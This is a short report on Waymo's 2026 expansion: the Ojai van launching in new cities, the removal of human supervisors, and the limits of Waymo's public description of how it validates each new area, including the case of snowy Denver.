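In May 2026, Waymo announced the Ojai's first public riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and named Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego among the next cities (*Same Driver, new vehicle*, 2026). In July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By mid-August, Waymo had permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026). A few days later, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported the Ojai's full launch in the first three cities.

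In its California filing, Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable" to new environments. It says it still completes a "thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area, and that it monitors performance and expands in steps. This broadly matches the procedure above, but Waymo's description doesn't give the number of test miles, the required results or the scores for each city, so readers can't tell whether Denver, with its regular snow, had to pass a harder test than San Diego.

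Waymo's planned launch of the Ojai van in Denver would combine new sensors with a new city and a snowy winter. If the van failed to detect more pedestrians in January than in summer, Waymo would need recordings from the old sensors in the same storms to tell whether the snow or the new sensors caused the increase.
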